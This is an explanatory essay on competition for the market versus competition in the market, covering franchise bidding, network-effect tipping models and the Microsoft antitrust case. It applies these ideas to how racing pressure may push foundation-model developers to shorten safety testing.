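# Competition for the market and competition in the market: foundation models and the pressure on safety

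## Two kinds of competition

Competition for the market is a contest to supply all or most of a market for some time. When a city invites companies to bid for its only water franchise, the bidders compete hard until the award, and afterwards every household buys from the winner. Competition in the market is continuing rivalry among sellers who all have customers at the same time, such as three bakeries on one street. A bakery that loses a customer can win her back the next day, while a company that loses the water franchise may have to wait thirty years for another chance to bid.

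Economists developed the distinction for public utilities, and antitrust lawyers later applied it to software. It is now relevant to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. One model can draft a lease, write a computer program and answer a customer's complaint. The companies that build the most capable ones (frontier models) have to decide how long to test a model before release and which safeguards to put on it. A safety trade-off is a choice to give up testing, safeguards or delay in exchange for speed, capability or lower cost, such as cutting a two-month test to two weeks because a rival is about to launch. The temptation to make that cut should depend on how much the developer could lose from the rival's launch. It can probably bear a few weeks of lost sales, but two months of testing is much harder to justify if the developer could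 lose the whole market for good.

### Chadwick's field and Demsetz's auction

In an 1859 paper, the English sanitary reformer Edwin Chadwick distinguished competition "for the field" from competition "within the field" of service. *Chadwick and Demsetz on Competition and Regulation* (Crain and Ekelund, 1976) reviews his cases, including London's water supply. Six of the city's seven water companies had begun as direct rivals, with two or three sets of pipes under many of the same streets, and had ended as local monopolies. They supplied bad water for part of the day, and nearly three-fifths of it ran to waste. Chadwick wanted a public authority to put the whole field up for bids. The winning company would hold it for a set period and owe the public a specified service in return. Paris had merged its gas companies on roughly this plan, and Chadwick reported that private customers paid 30%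 less afterwards.

Chadwick also applied the principle to funerals. London had between 600 and 700 undertakers for about 120 funerals a day, but a bereaved family had no time to compare prices, so each sale was in practice a small monopoly. Paris put its entire funeral trade out to bid every few years, with a scale of prices for nine classes of funeral. On Chadwick's figures, the average funeral cost just under £3 in Paris and nearly £14 in London. He was a campaigner, so his figures call for some caution, and funerals in the two cities were hardly comparable. He even applied the principle to bakeries. Paris controlled entry to the trade inside the city but not in the suburbs, and a study by the suburban bakers found their own bread worse and more expensive. John Stuart Mill, who read the paper in proof, could not see where the principle was to stop. Chadwick replied, "where waste stops".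 Both had a point, because whether sellers compete for a market or in it depends partly on how somebody has set the market up, and not only on what they sell.

Harold Demsetz, an American economist, revived the idea in 1968 in *Why Regulate Utilities?* He addressed a narrower case, natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the simplest example. A firm pays a fixed cost F however much it sells, plus c for each unit, so its average cost of supplying q units is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. In an invented example, water mains cost £1 million a year, each household adds £10, and the city has 100,000 households. One company can serve the city at £20 per household. If two companies each serve half the city with a full set of mains, they need £30 per household.

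So the city is better off with one supplier. The usual conclusion was that a government must regulate its price, since a lone seller might charge £50. Demsetz replied that many firms can bid to supply a market even if only one ends up supplying it. If the companies bid by naming the price they will charge, rivals can undercut any bid above £20, so the bidding should end close to £20, with a single supplier and no monopoly profit. Lester Telser objected that £20 is still twice what it costs to serve one more household, so someone willing to pay £15 goes without. That is true, but it is a much smaller problem than a price of £50.

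Demsetz's argument requires a ready supply of able bidders and a cost of collusion high enough to stop them from fixing the result. In the auction models that Joskow surveys, the winner's expected profit shrinks as the number of bidders rises, so some profit may well remain with only two or three bidders. If the contract is to be rebid, the winner must also not have gained a lasting advantage in the meantime. Most of the later debate has been about this last condition.

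### The incumbent's edge at renewal

Oliver Williamson thought that franchise bidding often fails. Williamson (1976), *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, tries to separate the services for which market methods work fairly well from those in which some kind of regulation is unavoidable. Victor Goldberg made a parallel case in the same year. They objected that the winner gains an advantage over its rivals once the contract begins. A water company, for example, lays pipes, trains staff and learns where the leaks are, so by the time the contract expires, the city depends on it and other bidders can't easily compete. *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a city with a 30-year water contract near its end. If the company doubts that the government will renew, it has a reason to let the pipes decay. If the government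 signals that it will renew, the company can let the service slip, because it has little to fear from other bidders.

Competition for the market also depends on what companies bid on. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, explain that bidding selects the best supplier fairly well when the buyer cares only about price, but much less well when quality and reliability also matter. In 1970 Oakland, California, offered a 15-year cable television franchise to the company that asked the lowest monthly fee for basic service. The award worked out badly, partly because such a simple criterion had encouraged misleading bids. The city and the company then disputed price, quality and timing, and the city could not or would not transfer the system to another operator. The safety of an AI model is also hard for buyers to specify, and a contest decided on price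 and visible capability will not necessarily select for it.

The evidence suggests that incumbents gain less than the theory predicts. Mark Zupan found that only 7 of 3,516 American cable communities failed to renew with their existing company, which suggests little real competition at renewal. But when he compared 59 renewal contracts with 66 new ones from the same period, only two of the six terms he examined differed significantly (the number of channels and the price of the main pay tier). Incumbents therefore do not seem to have extracted much from their position. Zupan attributed this to their concern for their reputation, to penalty clauses and to the cities' bargaining power, including the threat to run the service themselves. Crocker and Masten are more cautious. Over 20% of the communities in a separate survey reported major disputes, delays, poor quality or other problems, and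 neither line of research compared franchises with how regulation would have performed in the same places.

London's buses are an easier test, because a bus can move to another route when a contract ends. Iossa and Waterson (2017), in *Maintaining Competition in Recurrent Procurement Contracts*, followed 402 routes that Transport for London tendered more than once between 2003 and 2015, mostly on five-year contracts. The same company kept about 75% of them. The average number of bidders fell from 3.03 to 2.85, and the price rose 3.8% more than the contracts' cost formula would predict. Incumbents had an advantage, but about a quarter of the routes changed hands, and the losing companies were still available to bid.

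Joskow thinks franchise bidding suits services such as rubbish collection and ambulances, whose equipment can be moved to another town, but works poorly for pipes and wires. American cities tried it for gas, electricity and telephones in the late nineteenth century. Many of the long contracts broke down because of changing conditions and corruption, and by 1920 more than two-thirds of the states had set up commissions to regulate utilities instead. Crain and Ekelund doubt that the bidding ever did away with regulation. Chadwick assumed that an able and honest public body would run the bidding and enforce the contract, and a body with those duties closely resembles a regulator.

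An expected advantage at renewal also changes how suppliers compete for the first contract. Iossa and Waterson summarise a model by Lewis and Yildirim in which suppliers' costs fall with experience. Suppliers bid below cost for the early contracts because winning one makes the next easier to win. Later, one supplier gains a lead that no rival can match, and the buyer, who benefited from the low early bids, has no alternative. By this logic, competition is most intense while every supplier can still gain the lasting advantage.

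### Contests without an auctioneer

A market can go to one firm at a time even if, as with foundation models, nobody auctions it. The stakes for a loser then depend on how long the winner keeps the market.

Some contracts, such as those to run bus routes, come up for bids periodically. The winner gets the whole market on the terms it offered until a known date. Losers can bid again then, though the incumbent's experience may put them at a disadvantage.

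A single contest for a lasting monopoly has no such date. The winner keeps the market, at whatever price it can later charge, for as long as it can keep rivals out, and a loser may never have another real chance. One cause of such a monopoly is a network effect, where a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the ruling on the Windows monopoly by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, uses the telephone as its example, since every new subscriber is one more person to call. Citing Demsetz, the ruling describes competition in such markets as "for the field". With a network effect, a small lead in users can grow by itself until one supplier has most of the market, which economists call tipping.

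Switching costs, which are the money, time or accumulated data a customer loses by changing supplier, help the winner keep its position. In a 2011 survey of 244 public bodies cited by Iossa and Waterson, at least 40% thought it too costly to replace their computer system because so many other systems used its data. Multi-homing, the use of several competing suppliers at once, works against tipping. For example, if a software company sends some of its requests to one developer's model and the rest to another's, either developer can gain business from it without taking the whole account.

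Demsetz's argument offers little reassurance about this kind of contest. In his example, the city writes the winning price into a contract and holds the company to it. Firms that hope to own a market may also give up much of their expected profit beforehand, through low prices or free products, but their users have no contract that keeps the price down afterwards.

Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, described a less permanent kind of victory in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). In serial displacement, also called Schumpeterian competition, each leader holds its position only until a rival with a better product displaces it. The leader gets most of the market and high profits until the next wave of innovation, and nobody knows when that will come. A loser can try again whenever it has a better product. The D.C. Circuit, quoting the legal scholars Howard Shelanski and Gregory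 Sidak, describes this rivalry as proceeding "sequentially over time rather than simultaneously across a market". Microsoft argued that operating systems were such a market.

At any given moment, a lasting monopolist and a temporary leader look alike, because both have most of the customers and earn wide margins. Shelanski and Sidak observed that these margins may be a fair return on a risky investment or may be what customers pay because they cannot leave, and that in a fast-moving network industry both may be true at once. Since market shares cannot distinguish the two kinds of firm, one has to know how often the lead has changed and whether the next challenger faces obstacles that the last one did not.

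### Why a patent race is different

Commentators often call the rivalry among AI developers a race, and the best-known economic model of a race is the patent race. In most countries, the law gives the first inventor to file an exclusive right, usually for twenty years, and a competitor who files for the same invention a day later gets nothing.

Unlike a patent race, a market that tips may be won by a latecomer, because the winner is whoever has the users when it tips. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in 1975, about a year before JVC's VHS, but VHS took the market. The difference matters to a developer considering whether to hold a model back for another month of tests while a rival is two weeks behind. The delay would lose the developer everything in a patent race, but in a tipping market it loses only the users who go to the rival in the meantime, and the developer can still win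 them back if the market has not yet settled.

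## How a market tips to one supplier

Suppose two messaging apps cost the same and work equally well. Some people prefer the look of the first and others the second, but everybody also wants the app their friends use. If 60% of people use the first app this year, its share next year depends on whether people care more about an app's look or about being on the same app as their friends.

### A model with two products

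Call the products A and B, and line the users up by taste, from the one who likes A best (position 0) to the one who likes B best (position 1), with everyone else spread evenly between them. A user at position x gives up t·x by using A and t·(1 − x) by using B, so t is the strength of taste. She also gains the number a multiplied by the share of people who used the same product last period, so a is the strength of the network effect. If A's last share was s, she chooses A when

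a·s − t·x > a·(1 − s) − t·(1 − x).

Solving for x gives the position below which everybody chooses A, and that position is also A's next share:

next share = 1/2 + (a/t)(s − 1/2).

Each period, A's lead over an even split changes by a factor of a/t, growing if a/t is above 1 and shrinking if it is below 1. A's share can't go below zero or above 100%. Starting from 60%, the share changes very differently over time under two values of a/t.

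| Period | A's share if a/t = 0.5 | A's share if a/t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 65% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 51.25% | 83.75% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 100% |

If a/t is below 1, A's lead fades and the two products end up with half the market each. If a/t is above 1, A ends up with the whole market, which takes four periods from a starting share of 60% and ten from 51%.

The dividing line is at 1 because of B's most loyal user. Once everyone else is on A, she loses t in taste by joining them and gains a in company, so she switches if a is larger than t. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, call network effects "strong" under the same condition, when every user would rather do what the others do than have her own favourite. A market tips when network effects outweigh differences in taste. Network effects can be large. The survey reports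 an estimate by Brynjolfsson and Kemerer that the existing base of users accounted for up to 30% of the price of the leading spreadsheet in the late 1980s. But predicting whether a market will tip also requires t, which is harder to measure.

The model leaves out prices. A leader may raise its price and lose the users it gained, or keep the price low and gain more. Arthur and Ruszczynski found both patterns when they modelled firms setting prices over many periods. A large firm that cares mostly about near-term profit tends to lose share, while a patient one strengthens its position. The model also treats every user as valuing every other user equally. Many people care only about colleagues or family, so a small product can survive inside a group. The benefit of having more users may also level off, as some research on file-sharing networks found. If an app is as useful with 40% of the population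 on it as with 80%, a 60:40 split gives the leader no advantage.

Nor does the winner usually get everything. Economides, in *United States v. Microsoft*, a critique of the government's case, gives the results of a model he built with Frederick Flyer, in which three incompatible platforms end up with about 66%, 24% and 9% of sales. The second platform survives at roughly a seventh of the leader's price. A fourth entrant barely changes the figures for the first three. "Winner-take-most" is therefore a better description than "winner-take-all", and a few surviving rivals are weak evidence that a market has not tipped. (Falling average costs, as in training a large model, can also concentrate a market, but by a different route.)

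### Expectations and accidents

The users in this model look only at last year's share. In practice, someone choosing a product to use for years cares more about how many people will use it later. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, model this with several competing firms. Users first predict how big each firm's network will be, then the firms decide how much to sell, and an outcome counts only if the users' predictions turn out to be right.

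If the products are incompatible, more than one outcome can pass this test. All the firms may share the market equally. If the network effect is large enough compared with what people would pay for the product on its own, any one of them could also supply everybody, because people pay more for the product they expect to dominate, and this makes it dominate. Katz and Shapiro's theory shows that such a market can have one supplier, but it doesn't predict whether it will or which firm that would be.

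The same thing happens in the small model if users act on the share they expect. Take a/t = 1.5 and suppose that A had 60% last year, but everyone now expects B to take the whole market. Then everyone chooses B, and the expectation proves correct. With a/t = 0.5, the same expectation would bring B only 75%, so users would have to revise it. When expectations can decide the outcome, firms have a reason to announce products early and exaggerate their sales. Dranove and Gandal found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival video disc format, was enough to delay the adoption of DVD.

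In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) examined which product wins. In his model, users arrive one after another and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. In the basic case, summarised in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, each new user is equally likely to prefer either technology.

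Suppose each user values her favourite of two technologies 5 points more than the other, and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Users choose their favourite until one technology is six users ahead, after which everyone picks the leader. The order of arrival is random, like a series of coin tosses, so one technology will eventually get six ahead (after 36 arrivals, on average), but nobody can predict which. Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies would not easily dislodge it.

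Economists were slow to accept this. According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall guessed in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm "first gets a good start", but four leading journals rejected the first version of Arthur's model over six years. Farrell and Klemperer point out a weakness in the model. Its users care about earlier adopters and ignore later ones, which fits a technology that improves with experience better than it fits a telephone network. Foresight wouldn't necessarily prevent tipping, though, because a user who expects everyone after her to follow the leader has even more reason to follow it herself.

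### What can stop or reverse it

Multi-homing weakens the network effect. Suppose 40% of each app's users also keep the other app on their phones. Both apps now reach those people, so A's advantage in reach is 40% smaller and an a/t of 1.5 has the same effect as 0.9. A's share falls from 60% to 59% and then 58.1%, so the market doesn't tip. Credit cards are an example of multi-homing, since many shops accept several cards and many customers carry more than one.

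Compatibility has the same effect without the second app. If users of A can exchange messages with users of B, both groups enjoy the whole network and choose between the products on taste alone. In the small model, the next share is then 50%, whatever it was before. Katz and Shapiro likewise found that when all products are compatible, the only possible outcome is that every firm sells the same amount. They also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations, which have the most to lose from compatibility, tend to resist it even when it would benefit everyone taken together. In the early years of American telephone competition, the dominant Bell system refused to connect its customers to those of the new independent companies. The makers of WordPerfect wanted their program to be compatible with WordStar while WordStar led the market, but fought compatibility with their own challengers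 once they had the lead.

A market without compatible products may stay small instead of tipping to one supplier. Fax was invented in 1843, but systems remained incompatible for more than a century, and fax machines spread only after the industry agreed on a standard in the late 1970s.

Switching costs have a less straightforward effect, because they keep users with whichever supplier they already have. In the tipping case, with A at 60%, even the B user most inclined to move would gain only a tenth of t by switching. A switching cost larger than that keeps existing users split 60:40, but first-time users don't face this cost and can still tip the market as they arrive. If the market has already tipped to A, the same switching cost protects A's position.

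Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, describes another way switching costs work against tipping. A firm that must charge old and new customers the same price, and has many old ones, earns more by charging a high price than by cutting it to attract new customers. Smaller rivals can then win the new customers, so large shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow. But this only helps a rival that is willing to grow slowly. Where network effects are also strong, a small network attracts few people, and an entrant that tries to grow quickly has to pay the leader's customers to switch. Switching costs and network effects together can therefore shut out a rival that could have overcome either alone.

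Limited capacity caps the leader's share. If A can serve only 70% of users, its share goes from 60% to 65% to 70% and stops, and the remaining 30% have to use B even if they prefer A. How long B keeps them depends on how quickly A can expand. If A supplies computing services, it may have to wait for chips and data centres, and in the meantime B has customers and revenue that help it improve its own product.

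That leaves quality. Suppose that B's developers make an improvement worth q to every user. The formula for A's next share then has an extra term:

next share = 1/2 + (a/t)(s − 1/2) − q/(2t).

With a/t = 1.5 and A at 60%, B overtakes A if B's improvement is worth more than a tenth of t. If A already has the whole market, the improvement must be worth more than half of t, five times as much. No users switch until the improvement passes that level, and then all of them do, gradually. For example, an improvement worth 0.6t takes A's share from 100% to 95%, 87.5%, 76%, 59%, 34% and then zero. Any switching cost adds its full amount to the improvement required. When Andrew Grove ran the chip maker Intel, his rule of thumb was that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to succeed.

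The same product can win or fail depending on when it appears. The pre-tipping window is the period when market shares are still close enough for a small advantage to decide which supplier becomes dominant. After that, a rival needs either a very large improvement or a way to persuade users to switch together.

### Do better products win anyway?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that most of this is exaggerated, and that economists have "improperly modeled, incorrectly supported and inappropriately applied" the idea of a network externality. They argue that if everyone would be better off with another product, its owner can profit by persuading them to switch, and can use prices and contracts to do so. Their best evidence comes from software, where they compared programs' success with reviewers' ratings and found that the products with higher measured quality won.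 They also found that prices did not systematically rise after a market had tipped.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the most famous example of a bad standard, the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David had argued in 1985 that QWERTY became dominant through accidents, including a typing contest won by an especially good typist who happened to use it, and that it survived even though the later Dvorak layout was better. They replied that the evidence for Dvorak is mixed or weak, and that the difference may be only a few per cent.

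Farrell and Klemperer estimate how much typists benefit from using the common keyboard layout. New typists have no old habits to unlearn, yet they still choose QWERTY. If they spend a fifth of their working time typing, and QWERTY slows them by 5%, learning it costs them 1% of their potential earnings. Since they learn it anyway, the benefit of using the common layout must be worth at least that much to them. This is surprisingly large for a product that few people think of as having network effects. However, the calculation assumes that QWERTY is worse, which is disputed.

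Timothy Bresnahan's reply about software is stronger. He argues that firms really compete for these markets only in the rare periods when they are open, and that a product needs high quality to succeed then, but quality alone is not enough. If he is right, we would expect the products that won in open periods to have had good reviews. Testing his argument would require finding out whether better products also displaced established leaders, and how much better they had to be.

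The history of video recorders offers evidence both for and against the importance of network effects. Betamax had an early lead in users but still lost to VHS, which suggests that an early start doesn't decide everything. Economides attributes the victory of VHS to longer tapes, cheap licences for other manufacturers, and those manufacturers' wider distribution. But Betamax won in Mexico, according to a 1991 study by Landis Gabel, even though the machines there were presumably much the same. Klemperer thinks that sceptics who consider network effects generally unimportant are probably a minority among economists. That seems fair, but their evidence is a good reason not to assume that an early lead is safe.

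A market could go to a single firm even if the best product always won, and the losers would have just as much at stake. Much of the debate, however, is about whether an inferior product wins.

### Selling below cost

A firm that expects a market to tip has a reason to sell at a loss beforehand. Suppose two identical firms each face a cost of £50 per user, and 10 million people will choose a supplier this year. Next year the winner will have all 10 million and can charge them £80, while the loser will be out of business. The winner will then earn a profit of £30 per user, or £300 million. Either firm would therefore accept a loss of up to £30 per user now, so they should bid each other down to £20. At that price the winner only breaks even over the two years, because this year's users receive all of its future monopoly profit through the lower price.

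Farrell and Klemperer use a model of this kind to show that competition for the market can work well. If one firm could cut its cost next year to £45, it could afford to charge £15 this year, so it would win by charging slightly less than £20. The more efficient firm gets the market, and the early users get most of the benefit.

The calculation changes when the losing firm can't get its money back, as with spending on advertising or research. A firm with an even chance of winning £300 million should spend no more than £150 million on the attempt. The two firms together may still spend the full £300 million, but much of it may now go on things of little use to anyone.

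The firms will probably spend less than this, mainly because what a firm should pay depends on the difference between winning and losing. If the loser could still earn £100 million from a loyal minority, winning is worth only £200 million more than losing, and the price need not fall below £30. Klemperer makes a similar point about switching costs. A firm that sells nothing this year can usually win some of its rival's less attached customers next year, so it has less reason to fight for them now.

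The winner may also lose its position to a better product. If there is an even chance that this happens before it collects anything, the expected value of the prize falls from £300 million to £150 million, and the lowest sensible price rises to £35. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right that prices don't generally rise after tipping, firms that looked at past cases would expect an even smaller prize.

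Some firms would like to spend the full amount but can't. Lenders may not want to finance years of losses for an uncertain monopoly. Very low prices also attract people who sign up but never use the product, which adds little to a network whose value comes from use. If nobody owns a product, as with the Linux operating system, no single firm would collect the later profits, so none has much reason to pay for the early losses. Klemperer expects this to favour products with an owner, even when the open alternative is as good.

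A firm that everyone expects to win may need to spend almost nothing. Suppose users believe Microsoft could always improve its product enough to win back the market if it lost a year's customers. They will choose Microsoft now, and it may never have to make the improvement. A rival could offer a better deal and still lose, because each user would have to accept it without knowing whether the others would.

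Firms that compete hard for early users can charge low prices, spend on marketing or rush a product out. For an AI developer, rushing a release may mean cutting its tests short.

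## The applications barrier: United States v. Microsoft and AI platforms

In the messaging example, people want the app that their friends use. Someone buying a computer in the 1990s cared more about which programs it could run, and most programs ran on Windows. Software companies wrote for Windows because most customers used it. A new platform has trouble attracting users without software and developers without users, a problem known as the applications barrier to entry.

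The applications barrier was central to *United States v. Microsoft*. The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. After a 76-day trial, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the facts in his *Findings of Fact*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006) reproduces his passages on Windows and its rivals. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld his main conclusion, that Microsoft had unlawfully protected a monopoly, but rejected several of his other conclusions and his order to split the company in two.

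### Why developers wrote for Windows

A program is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to copy, so its developer wants to sell as many copies as possible. But the same program won't run on every operating system. Programs use application programming interfaces (APIs) to call ready-made routines in the operating system, such as one that draws a box on the screen, and every operating system has different APIs. Moving a program to a second system, known as porting, means adapting every part that uses APIs.

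Suppose that porting a program costs £200,000, that one user in a hundred will buy it, and that each copy earns £20. If the second system has N users, porting pays when

N × 1/100 × £20 > £200,000,

so the system needs more than a million users. BeOS, a small operating system for multimedia work, had about 750,000. On these invented figures it would bring in £150,000, and the developer would lose money. A system with 100 million users would bring in £20 million.

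Users wanted a wider choice of programs than they would ever run. A buyer might take up something new next year, or dislike the first program she tried and want an alternative. She would also want new versions of her favourites promptly. Microsoft argued on appeal that a rival couldn't possibly need as many programs as Windows had, since nobody uses more than a tiny fraction of them. The D.C. Circuit replied that a large stock of programs reassures buyers that they will be able to meet needs they can't yet predict.

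The district court counted more than 70,000 programs for Windows, against more than 12,000 for Apple's Mac OS, about 2,500 for IBM's OS/2 at its peak and about 1,000 for BeOS. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed the Windows figure. It checked the productivity software on sale at Amazon and, after removing duplicates and programs for other systems, found no more than 1,300 separate Windows programs. A retailer's catalogue probably omits much specialised business software, and the same method would presumably have reduced the rivals' totals too. Still, the objection shows that 70,000 is a poor measure of what an entrant needed, and the experience of OS/2 is better evidence that the barrier existed.

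IBM launched OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars on attracting developers and copying some of the Windows APIs. At its peak, OS/2 had 10% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. In 1996 IBM stopped trying to attract developers and kept OS/2 as a niche product, mainly for banks, at about two and a half times the price of Windows 98. In 1995, while it still had hopes for OS/2, IBM calculated that its own PC business would lose 70% to 90% of its sales if it didn't install Windows 95.

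A rival might try to pay developers to write for its system, but paying enough of them would cost far more than the likely return. Each developer would write for the new system if the others did, so most wait. A few start early because the only word processor on a new system gets every customer who wants one. Once each major category has its first program, that advantage is gone, and the system may stall with few users and too little choice of software to attract more.

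In theory, a rival could have solved the problem by copying the Windows APIs, since Windows programs would then run on its system unchanged. IBM tried this and failed despite a massive investment. There were thousands of APIs, and Microsoft kept adding more. Microsoft's own new versions of Windows included the old APIs, so existing programs kept working.

Microsoft argued that none of this was a barrier, because Windows was just popular and every supplier had to spend money on developers. Microsoft itself spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on them. Economists disagree about whether a cost that everyone bears counts as a barrier to entry. The D.C. Circuit didn't need to settle this, because Microsoft had never entered against a rival as established as Windows later became. The barrier also protected the leading system whatever its quality, so it could keep out a better system.

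### The browser as a way round the barrier

Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994. Few people would give up Windows for a new operating system, but many would install a browser on top of it. Navigator had its own APIs and ran on more than fifteen operating systems. A program that relied only on Navigator's APIs would run on all of those systems without porting.

Java, from Sun Microsystems, offered something similar. It combined a programming language and a library of routines with a "virtual machine", a program that translates Java code into instructions for the underlying operating system. In May 1995 Netscape agreed to include Java with every copy of Navigator, which put Java on many Windows computers without Microsoft's help.

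This kind of software is called middleware because it sits between the operating system and the programs. In the example above, middleware cuts the cost of porting from £200,000 to almost nothing, so even 750,000 users are worth serving. If most programs moved to middleware, buyers could choose an operating system on price and quality alone.

According to the district court, Navigator and Java together had fewer than a thousand APIs, while Windows 98 had nearly ten thousand. Microsoft still took them seriously as a threat to Windows. In a May 1995 memo, "The Internet Tidal Wave", its chairman, Bill Gates, warned that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". The next month Microsoft's representatives offered Netscape a "special relationship" in which Microsoft would supply the browser for Windows 95 and leave browsers for other systems to Netscape. They made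 it clear that Netscape's answer would determine how soon it got the technical information it needed for Windows 95.

### Winning a monopoly and defending one

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on monopolies, prohibits acquiring or keeping one by improper means. A firm that wins its market through a better product, good business judgement or luck has not broken the law. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Windows might well have become dominant through fair competition, and the case was about what Microsoft did afterwards.

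The court tested each act in turn, with mixed results. The plaintiffs had to show that the act harmed competition, not merely a competitor. Microsoft could then offer a justification, such as a better or cheaper product. If the plaintiffs couldn't rebut it, they had to show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

| What Microsoft did | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barred PC makers from removing its browser's icon, changing the start-up sequence or promoting rivals on the desktop | Unlawful | It closed off one of the two cheapest ways to distribute a browser |
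| Barred PC makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop at start-up | Lawful | Such a change would drastically alter Microsoft's copyrighted work |
| Took its browser off the list of removable programs and mixed its code with that of Windows | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no specific justification |
| Overrode the user's choice of browser in some situations | No liability | The plaintiffs didn't rebut Microsoft's technical reasons |
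| Gave its browser away and paid internet access providers for signing up users | Lawful | An attractive price is normal competition |
| Signed exclusive contracts with access providers | Unlawful | They covered 14 of the top 15 in North America |
| Signed exclusive deals with software developers and Apple | Unlawful | They closed further routes to rival browsers |
| Made promotional deals with websites | No liability | There was too little evidence of an effect on Navigator |
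| Built a faster version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's | Lawful | It ran programs faster and did not in itself harm competition |
| Misled Java developers and threatened Intel | Unlawful | Microsoft had no pro-competitive explanation |

Microsoft could legally give its browser away and improve it, but it broke the law when it used its power over Windows, or the programs that ran on it, to keep rivals from reaching users. It also used Mac Office to put pressure on Apple. About 90% of Mac users with an office suite used Microsoft's, and Apple was in such trouble in 1997 that losing Office might have been fatal. Gates called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the cancellation of Mac Office. Within a month, Apple had agreed to make Microsoft's browser the default on its computers.

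The conduct over Java was less visible. Microsoft gave developers tools that produced programs that ran only on Windows, while letting them believe the programs would run anywhere. One internal document listed the goal "Kill cross-platform Java", which Microsoft would do by growing the market for an altered version of Java.

Microsoft's last defence was that no one had proved its conduct had preserved its monopoly. The trial judge had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would have opened up the market without that conduct. The appeal court did not require such proof, because no one can reconstruct how a product would have developed if its rival had behaved differently. It was enough that Navigator and Java were real threats at an early stage and that excluding such threats could reasonably help to preserve a monopoly. A stricter rule would reward a monopolist for acting against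 rivals as early as possible.

### Competition "for the field"

Microsoft also argued that its position was less secure than it looked because software changed so fast. The D.C. Circuit discussed the theory behind this argument before turning to the evidence. It noted that even where firms compete "for the field", the winner's "entrenchment may be temporary, because innovation may alter the field altogether".

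The court declined to say whether operating systems were a case of serial displacement, because the answer "does not appreciably alter our mission". Some scholars wanted courts to be stricter in such markets because a monopolist that shuts out rivals may discourage innovation, while others pointed out that the prospect of a durable monopoly may encourage it. The court thought network effects and rapid innovation might offset each other, so a judge would have to look closely at each market anyway.

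Microsoft asked the court to judge whether it had monopoly power by its behaviour instead of its market share, but did not ask for different rules of conduct. It said that it spent about 17% of its revenue on research and charged little for Windows, as a company facing real competition would. The court answered that monopolists also have reasons to innovate, and that a low price today can bring in more users and strengthen the applications barrier.

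The appeals court's main answer was that a firm can have monopoly power even if it will eventually be displaced. Monopoly power is the power to raise prices well above the competitive level without losing too many customers, and only substitutes that will arrive fairly soon can prevent that. Windows had more than 95% of its market, or over 80% with Apple included. Handheld devices and programs that ran on websites might threaten it one day, but the trial judge had found that neither would do so in the near future, and Microsoft didn't challenge that finding.

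So a company can't excuse its conduct by showing that it competes for the market. The ruling is less useful for deciding whether a given market has this kind of competition, because the court deliberately left that question open.

### Why the browser claim failed

The government also accused Microsoft of trying to monopolise browsers. Judge Jackson agreed, but the appeal court reversed him and did not give the plaintiffs a second chance to prove the claim. To prove an attempt, they had to show anticompetitive conduct, intent to monopolise, and a "dangerous probability" of success. The court considered only the last. Nobody can monopolise a market that new rivals can easily enter, so the plaintiffs had to define the browser market and show that substantial barriers to entry would protect it.

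The plaintiffs neither defined a browser market nor showed that barriers to entry would protect it. Judge Jackson, the trial judge, had described the market in three different ways, and the plaintiffs never explained which products counted as substitutes. They argued that a barrier would arise because websites would be designed for the leading browser, just as developers wrote programs for the leading operating system. But they had no evidence of what it would cost to adapt a website to another browser, or of whether website owners had the same reasons as software developers to avoid that cost. Jackson had cited studies showing that people were reluctant to change browsers, but as far as the appeal court could tell, they were no more reluctant than people are to change brands of cereal.

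Later events mostly support the court's caution. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, recount that Microsoft's browser did drive Netscape's out of the market. But Firefox followed in 2004 and Google's Chrome in 2008, and by around 2012 Chrome had overtaken Microsoft. That is still more than a decade of dominance, and the lawsuit may have helped the newcomers by restraining Microsoft. (The slowness of enforcement is a problem in itself.)

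The same standard makes sense for AI. A chatbot with most of the users, or even one whose owner behaves aggressively, may not be protected by a barrier to entry. To tell whether it is, one has to know what a new rival would lack and how much it would cost to supply.

### What could play the part of Windows programs

Commentators have proposed many AI versions of the applications barrier, but some are only switching costs. A Windows program made Windows more attractive to people who had never used it. A company's tuned prompts make it harder for that company to leave its AI provider, but they don't attract other customers. As the last section explained, switching costs alone tend to keep existing customers where they are, while it takes a network effect to tip a market.

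Apps inside chatbots come closest to Windows programs. Suppose a train company builds an app that lets people book tickets within a chat. If people choose their chatbot partly for its apps, and the train company builds only for the largest chatbot, both halves of the Windows loop are present. The same could happen with tools for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. An agent that can read a calendar, issue a refund and file an expense claim is more useful than one that can only write about them, and someone has to build each connection to these systems.

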